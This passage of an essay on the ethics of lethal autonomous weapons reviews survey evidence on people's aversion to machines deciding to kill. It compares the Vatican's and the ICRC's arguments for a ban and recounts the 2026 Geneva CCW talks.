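These studies show that people object even when a machine's decision has turned out well. But one good result doesn't show that the machine is reliable, and participants could reasonably have thought it had been lucky. To apply the equal-performance test, researchers have to tell participants how often each decision-maker is right.

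Bigman and Gray did this in their last study, though only for the medical case. When the computer and the doctor both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the computer. Most participants therefore gave up their preference for the doctor when the improvement was large enough. The other 28% chose the doctor even though, at those rates, 20 more decisions in every 100 would turn out badly.

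The improvement had much less effect when people couldn't compare the two directly. In another version of the study, each participant read about either the doctor or the computer, and learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 for acceptability, while a doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who read a news story about one autonomous weapon are in a similar position.

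Participants thought that machines could do some thinking but hardly any feeling, and these beliefs statistically explained much of the aversion. This finding is equally consistent with Skerker and colleagues' argument that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, the metaphysical objection that only a being with a mind can hold authority, and the practical objection that something without feelings will make worse choices. When Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people credited it with slightly more feeling but did not find its decisions significantly more acceptable.

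They also asked 100 people who should decide about the operation. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. Most people were therefore happy for a machine to help, as long as a person had the final say. The question didn't specify how carefully the doctor would consider the advice, and lack of careful consideration was the problem with the 20-second approvals in Gaza.

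People accept some decisions by machines when lives are at stake. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, 69.2% of respondents found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes experiments in which people approved of human nurses, but not robot nurses, forcing a patient to take medication, yet approved of either disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. One explanation is that people mind a machine overriding someone's rights more than they mind it making a moral choice. That would fit an objection about authority, though people may judge machines differently on a battlefield than in a hospital.

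### An equally accurate drone and an accountable officer

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka came closest to applying the equal-performance test to weapons. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. A commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one, and a computer program for the other. Because both drones kill, a participant's choice between them can't simply reflect a dislike of war.

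The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, each given different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. They report that 7% of the first group chose the autonomous drone. The other percentages in the table are approximate because they were calculated from the article's odds ratios.

| What people read | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of either risk | 7% |
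| The risks are equal | 13% |
| The risks are equal, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | 16% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | 66% |

The third group's scenario is almost exactly the equal-performance test, and about 84% of that group still wanted a human pilot. If people objected only because they feared mistakes or a lack of accountability, the two drones should have been about equally popular.

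The practical explanation could still be right in two ways. First, people may not have believed that the risks were equal. A separate group of 300 Americans, who received no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. Telling people otherwise may not fully change their minds. But even people in this group who thought the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the piloted drone, so disbelief is probably not the whole explanation.

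People may also have had different practical worries. In a further survey, people who thought autonomous drones were less likely to complete the mission were also less likely to choose them. To rule out every practical reason, an experiment would also have to make the drones equally likely to complete the mission.

The 84% figure also doesn't measure how strongly people object, because participants had to choose one drone, and someone with a very slight preference for the pilot counted the same as someone horrified by the alternative. The fourth group's choices are better evidence of that. When the autonomous drone was only somewhat safer, about 61% chose it, so a modest improvement in safety seems to have been enough to outweigh a preference for the pilot for roughly half of the participants. The remaining 39% may have objected strongly enough to accept some extra civilian deaths, or they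 may not have trusted the figures.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, extended this work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive overall, as in the nine-country survey.

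### The reasons people give

When the researchers asked the Americans in the first group to explain their choice, most of those who preferred the human pilot said that a person would make fewer mistakes. Some gave reasons that better accuracy wouldn't address. One wrote that if a drone was killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Only eight of the 216 people in that group mentioned responsibility, and nobody used the word "dignity".

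People give different answers when a pollster suggests the reasons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 66% of opponents agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might malfunction. When people use their own words, mistakes come first instead. Neither method shows for certain why they object, because people can easily agree with a moral reason that someone else has suggested, and they may write down the reason that is easiest to explain.

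The researchers also tried to measure concern for dignity directly. A month after the experiment, they asked 836 of the participants whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", and whether an automatic execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity. People who agreed more with these statements were more likely to choose the piloted drone, but the link was no longer significant when the autonomous drone was safer. The second question is about who has the authority to kill, so the measure mixes dignity with a concern closer to the playing God objection.

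In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 41% said it was less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do it, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. So some people think killing by machine is worse, but not because it is a greater insult to the person who dies.

In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two American surveys to separate how strong people's moral convictions were from whether they objected to the weapons themselves or to their results. Moral conviction was common, but some people's attitudes depended on results, especially on whether civilians would be protected. A moral conviction can itself concern results, since someone who feels very strongly that killing civilians is wrong may be willing to use a machine that kills fewer of them.

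### Religious belief

None of these experiments tests whether people object because they think only God should decide who lives and who dies. Jungherr and colleagues took account of age, gender and education, but not religion. No published study seems to have measured whether religious belief makes people more opposed to machines that kill, which is surprising given how often people describe the objection in religious terms.

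Psychologists have studied the idea of playing God in other areas. *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) describes seven experiments with more than 3,500 Americans. According to the magazine Nautilus, people who thought a technology involved playing God wanted more restrictions on it.

Waytz and Young also produced a questionnaire that could be useful for studying weapons. One of its statements is "Decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans". This doesn't mention machines, so anyone who agrees with it should object to a human sentry as well as to a sentry gun. Another statement is "Some domains should be governed by a nonhuman authority rather than by humans", which a supporter of autonomous weapons could accept.

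The closest work on AI is *God or the Machine?*, which studied religious belief and negative attitudes to AI among 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans. It considered aversion to playing God as a possible explanation, along with the belief that God created humans in his own image. But it asked about AI in general, and people might be anxious about AI for reasons unrelated to killing, such as their jobs or their children's schooling.

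An experiment could separate the metaphysical reading from the respect-based one by using the case from section 1 in which the soldiers on both sides agree to face each other's machines. Researchers could test whether the soldiers' agreement changes the answers of religious and non-religious people to the same extent.

Another approach is to change how participants see the target. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes an experiment in the United States and Israel that varies how words or pictures present the target and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. Lushenko had not yet reported results. If people objected less to the machine deciding when the target seemed less human, their objection would probably involve respect.

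### What a common intuition can prove

Even if every experiment found that people dislike killing by machine, those people could all be mistaken. A survey in Hume's time might have found that many people thought inoculation usurped the business of providence. That would have been good evidence of why they refused inoculation, but not that inoculation was wrong.

Intuitions count for something in ethics. It is hard to argue that punishing an innocent person is wrong without relying at some point on the intuition that it is. But an intuition deserves less trust when it changes for no good reason. In Bigman and Gray's last study, participants responded strongly to a computer's better record when they saw it next to a doctor's, but hardly at all when they read about the computer alone. The computer's record was the same both times, so at least one of these reactions must be unreliable.

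How much public opinion matters also depends on how the objection is read. Finding out how often a drone hits the wrong target requires testing it, not relying on people's guess of 55%, and a poll cannot show whether God has given anyone authority to kill. But Sparrow's argument about respect rests on convention, so on his account public opinion is direct evidence of whether the wrong exists. The 71% who saw no difference in dignity between the two drones are therefore a problem for his argument in particular, though he could reply that some of them may already have thought that killing people by remote control was undignified.

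## The Vatican's and the Red Cross's calls for a ban

The Vatican and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both want a treaty against machines that choose to kill people. The Vatican is a religious authority and the ICRC is a secular organisation that promotes the laws of war, so comparing their arguments can show how much the objection depends on God. If it depends heavily on God, the Vatican should have an argument that the ICRC could not use.

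### What two popes have said

In June 2024, Pope Francis asked the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to ban lethal autonomous weapons. He said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). He also warned that humanity would have no hope if people lost the ability to make decisions about their own lives.

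That warning fits a patient on the British liver list better than it fits a soldier. A soldier under fire has little control over whether he dies, even when a human is shooting, so it isn't obvious that a machine takes any control away from him.

In the same speech, Francis drew a more useful distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose, by using fixed criteria or statistics to pick one of several options, but only a person can decide. This helps with the difficulty in section 2 that a thing without a mind seems unable to usurp authority. On Francis's account, the problem is that the weapon's technical choice replaces a decision that a person should have made.

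The G7 leaders did not take up the ban. PBS's *Pope Francis will be first pontiff to address G7 summit* reports that they recognised the need for "a framework for responsible development and use".

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that repeats Francis's sentence about machines. It objects that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment. It adds that they could set off an arms race and that they make war easier to wage, which undermines the principle that war should be a last resort.

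Francis's successor, Leo XIV, gave a fuller argument in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) that he signed in May 2026. The central passage, which the American bishops quote in USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), argues in steps, the second and third of which are implied.

1. Moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, so it "cannot be reduced to calculation".
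2. Artificial systems can only calculate.
3. A decision to kill someone requires moral judgment.

Conclusion: nobody may entrust such a decision to an artificial system.

Leo applies the conclusion to "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions", which covers more than weapons. When the British formula allocates a liver to one patient and another dies waiting, that death is as irreversible as one caused by a missile strike. Leo may not have had transplants in mind, and he could reply that the people who wrote the formula made the decision. But Heller makes the same argument about the people who write a weapon's targeting rules.

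Leo also argues from consequences. He thinks any technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face makes them readier to use violence. According to PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*, the encyclical connects this to the rule that armed force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence. If he is right, the same objection applies to artillery and high-altitude bombing.

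Leo returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, during a Vatican conference on AI that Austria's Catholic news agency, Kathpress, covered in *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. He said decisions about life and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). The officer in section 6 who spent 20 seconds on each name did not meet this standard, because he oversaw the software without being informed.

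### Whether the Vatican argues from God's right over life

None of these arguments depends on the claim that only God may decide who dies, although the Church has a similar doctrine. Its Catechism teaches that God alone is the lord of life, and that nobody may therefore directly kill an innocent human being.

The doctrine is of little use here, probably because it protects only the "innocent." It forbids both soldiers and machines to attack civilians, but it doesn't protect enemy soldiers, whom Aquinas thought an army could kill under a ruler's authority.

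The American bishops come closest to a religious argument about authority. They quote a psalm, "The heavens belong to the Lord, but he has given the earth" to human beings, to support their view that judgments over life and death must remain with living consciences. This resembles the argument in section 2 that God lent humans an authority they may not lend again, and it has the same gap, because the psalm does not specify what tools humans may use to govern the earth.

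Belief in God still underlies the argument, because Catholics believe that people have dignity because they are made in God's image. But Leo's steps don't mention God, and an atheist who thinks people have dignity for some other reason could accept all of them. The Vatican's main argument is therefore about human moral judgment. The phrase about recognising the other as a person also makes it similar to the respect-based reading. The argument from consequences is supplementary.

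It is less clear whether the Vatican's objection would pass the equal-performance test. In November 2026 the Holy See, which represents the Church in diplomacy, submitted a paper to the weapons talks in Geneva. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See argued that distinguishing combatants from civilians, and weighing civilian harm against military gain, require "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues. If these virtues are needed because a machine without them would kill the wrong people, the objection is practical and could be met by building better machines. But if the virtues matter in themselves, the objection holds however well machines perform. Leo's argument suggests the second interpretation, since it would apply even to a calculation that always gave the right answer.

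*Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Leo has also called machines "tools, not persons". That invites the reply from section 2 that an officer may kill with a tool. Francis's distinction suggests Leo's best answer, which is that an officer who lets a tool choose has not decided who dies. But gunners who shell a trench have not decided who dies either.

The Vatican also has a difficulty that the Red Cross avoids. InfoVaticana reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Bulgaria that same week, said the pope considers just war theory outdated. If that meant no state has the authority to order killing in war, there would be no legitimate authority for a machine to usurp, and the Vatican's objection would be to war in general. In its Geneva paper, the Red Cross doesn't dispute that countries may defend themselves. It asks that the decision to kill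 be made by a person who can answer for it.

### The Red Cross since 2018

In August 2017, the ICRC held a two-day meeting of independent experts, including Robert Sparrow, and published its conclusions in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). In it, the ICRC asked whether states may cede life-and-death decisions to machines "irrespective of compliance with international law". This question is close to the equal-performance test, because a machine that complied with the law would still have to pass a further moral test.

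The ICRC accepts that there is a serious case for autonomous weapons, which might be more precise and reliable than people and could help armies meet their duty to protect their own soldiers. But it gives most weight to arguments that do not depend on how advanced the technology is. It argues that a person must intend an attack, and that what the weapon does must be linked closely enough to that intention for the attack to remain that person's act. The ICRC says that an attack without this link undermines the dignity of its victims, because it matters how people die as well as whether they do. It also says that responsibility for killing cannot pass to a machine.

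This is very nearly Leo's argument, with the ICRC's agency, responsibility and dignity in place of his conscience, responsibility and recognising a person. The ICRC is a secular body and reached much the same position eight years before the encyclical, which is good evidence that the position doesn't depend on belief in God. The agreement doesn't show that the position is true, and the Vatican and the ICRC may well have influenced each other.

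The ICRC's version leaves more room for compromise, because the link between intention and result can be closer or looser. A weapon that searches for targets for ten minutes over one square kilometre stays closer to what its user intended than one that searches for a week over a whole province. Limits on time, area and type of target can therefore address part of the ICRC's concern.

In 2018 the ICRC said only that its ethical concerns might "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons that target people. In May 2021 it recommended that states prohibit them, along with autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons it recommended restrictions, such as limiting targets to things that are military by nature, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and making sure that a person can step in and switch them off.

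In 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots supported the appeal in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). Spoljaric and Guterres renewed it in August 2026, describing "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line that the world was close to crossing. The same month, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain.

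On 3 December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, an article on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, again urged a specific ban on weapons that target people. The blog publishes outside contributors as well as staff, and its general policy is that posts don't represent the ICRC's position unless otherwise indicated. The article is therefore not an official statement, though the ICRC has called for the same ban since 2021.

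### The Martens clause and the public's repugnance

The ICRC's moral argument has some legal basis in the Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. States put the clause in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. It provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants still have the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

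The clause stops a state from arguing that it may use a new weapon just because no treaty forbids it. Lawyers disagree about what else it does. Some think a weapon can be unlawful because it offends humanity or public conscience. Others treat the clause as an ethical guideline that gives states a reason to write new treaties.

If the clause is a legal test, someone has to determine what the public conscience is. The ICRC cites opinion polls, which in 2018 suggested general opposition to autonomous weapons. The surveys in section 7 make such polls harder to rely on, because people's answers changed with the wording and with what they learned about accuracy. The ICRC also counts the views of veterans, doctors, victims and religious figures. Leo's encyclical is therefore evidence of the public conscience even for lawyers who reject its theology, but so is a general's statement that the weapons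 would save lives.

Repugnance has helped to produce treaties before. The ICRC called chemical weapons "barbaric" in 1918, and in 1995 it welcomed the ban on blinding lasers as a "victory of civilization over barbarity". But people could describe the injuries those weapons caused, such as burned lungs or lost sight, whereas a bullet from an automatic gun makes the same wound as one from a sentry's rifle. Armed forces' worry about their own soldiers' eyes also helped bring about the laser ban.

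Repugnance alone is a poor basis for a law. Some people in Hume's time felt it about inoculation, and banning inoculation would have led to many deaths. A law also restricts people who don't share the feeling, so they are entitled to a reason they can examine. Repugnance can fade as people get used to a weapon, which was the weakness in Sparrow's appeal to convention.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who attended the ICRC's 2017 meeting, looks for a reason behind the feeling. He thinks these weapons only carry out decisions that people programmed, but still replace human agency with something worse. A soldier who has an enemy in his sights can decide not to shoot, perhaps out of pity, even when shooting would be lawful, whereas a machine will attack any lawful target it finds.

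This is a better argument than repugnance because people can dispute it. One objection is that a cruise missile or a fired shell can't take pity on anyone either. Leveringhaus can answer that a person could have held back shortly before firing, knowing roughly what the weapon would hit. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that spend a long time searching for targets. It may also persuade someone that the machines are morally worse without persuading them to support a ban, because an army that values the chance of mercy might still care more about making fewer mistakes.

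### Why a machine might select objects but not people

The GGE's rolling text of December 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as one that can engage "a target", which may be a person or a thing. The ICRC wants to ban such weapons from selecting people as targets, but would still let them select some things, within limits.

| System | What the software selects | Under a ban on targeting people |
|---|---|---|
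| Aegis in its most automatic mode | Missiles and aircraft | Allowed |
| Harpy drone | Radars | Allowed |
| The weapon in section 1 with three munitions | Three of twelve armoured vehicles | Allowed |
| Sentry gun in a fully automatic mode | People | Banned |
| Lavender | People | Outside the ban, because a person approves each name |

The third row is a difficult case for the ban. If each vehicle has a crew of three, a weapon that selects three vehicles selects nine people to die. The ban would let an army use that weapon but not one that selected nine soldiers on foot, even if those soldiers were just as liable to be killed.

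One defence of the line is that machines recognise objects more reliably than they recognise who may be attacked. A tank is a military target because of what it is, but whether a person may be attacked depends on what he is doing. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or surrendering. This practical defence has limits, since the Patriot battery in section 4 mistook an allied aircraft for a missile.

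A better defence is that people can get away from an object. If a weapon targets only vehicles, the other crews may have time to climb out and run after the first vehicle is hit, and the weapon will then destroy empty vehicles, whereas one that targets people would follow them. The crews therefore have a chance to save themselves by giving up their means of fighting. That chance is sometimes small, because a crew may have no warning and a pilot may have no time to eject.

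The 1997 mine ban treaty makes a similar distinction. It forbids mines that a person's presence sets off, but not mines that only a vehicle sets off. Its supporters had a practical reason, since farmers and children usually cross old battlefields on foot.

The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is much harder to defend on the metaphysical reading. If a machine has no authority over human life, it has none over the lives of people in a vehicle. Killing the crew with a machine that never detected them also doesn't obviously show them more respect than killing them with one that did. The ICRC partly accepts this, saying that its concerns are "most acute" for weapons that target people directly, but that they might also justify limits on weapons aimed at objects, depending on the risk to human life. It therefore treats the distinction as a matter of degree, although the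 slogan that machines should not make life-and-death decisions is absolute.

The Holy See's proposal is closer to the slogan than the ICRC's. As InfoVaticana describes it, the treaty would also prohibit systems that could cause casualties by accident. Read literally, that would ban almost any weapon that explodes near people, including missile defences that few people object to. The ICRC's narrower rule is less consistent with the principle behind it but easier for governments to accept. They would also have to give up fewer weapons, because as far as the ICRC knew in 2018, every sentry gun in use still needed a person's permission to fire.

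Whoever drafts such a ban will also have to decide what counts as an object. Suppose a drone searches for rifles. Rifles are military by nature, but a drone that dives at a rifle in a soldier's hands is targeting the soldier. The treaty could count anything a person wears or carries as part of the person, but drafters would still have to decide whether a drone that dives at a motorcycle is targeting its rider.

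Lavender is a bigger omission, because the ban would not have removed any names from its list. Leo's demand for informed oversight would apply to Lavender, and a treaty that set a standard for human control over every attack might too.

### The case against a ban

Russia mainly argues that existing law already governs these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms.

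Both countries have an interest in building the weapons, but that doesn't make their argument bad. The laws of war already forbid attacks aimed at civilians and attacks that do them excessive harm. A weapon that can't be used within those rules is already unlawful to use. If using a weapon instead of soldiers would lead to fewer violations, a ban would forbid the safer option.

Most governments in Geneva answered that nobody wrote the laws of war with automatic targeting in mind. They have a point, because those laws mostly cover whom an army may attack and how, and cover much less about who or what may make that choice. The playing God objection is about the missing rule on who or what may choose. But a government that takes a practical view of the objection can reasonably ask why such a rule is needed if the outcomes are lawful.

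Opponents can also doubt that a ban would hold. In 1139 a Church council forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, but armies kept using them. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, all of which border Russia, have left the mine ban treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A state that expects its neighbour to send autonomous weapons may not want to rely on slower human decisions. The chemical weapons ban has lasted better, although some governments have broken it, so a ban on autonomous weapons could fail but would not necessarily do so.

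None of this directly addresses Leo's argument. If entrusting the decision to a machine is wrong in itself, a country can't justify doing it because its enemy does, just as it couldn't justify torture that way. But if one side ignored a ban, many people on the other side could die, and a government responsible for protecting them would need to be very sure that the principle is right.

### Where the Geneva talks stand

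The CCW's member countries met from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. The account is detailed but not neutral, since Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants binding rules. By Thursday evening some delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed sure what that meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still called for countries to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".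 Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to that phrase. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The experts' group has until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and countries will decide only then whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days after the conference closed, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control.

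Guterres's deadline has therefore passed without a treaty or even formal negotiations. The new mandate neither mentions nor rules out a ban on targeting people, and either Russia or the United States can veto one.

Løvold concludes that governments wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly is one possibility, because no country has a veto there, and 164 states backed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Supporters of the mine ban also went outside the CCW, after it agreed only to restrict mines. They had a treaty within two years, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.
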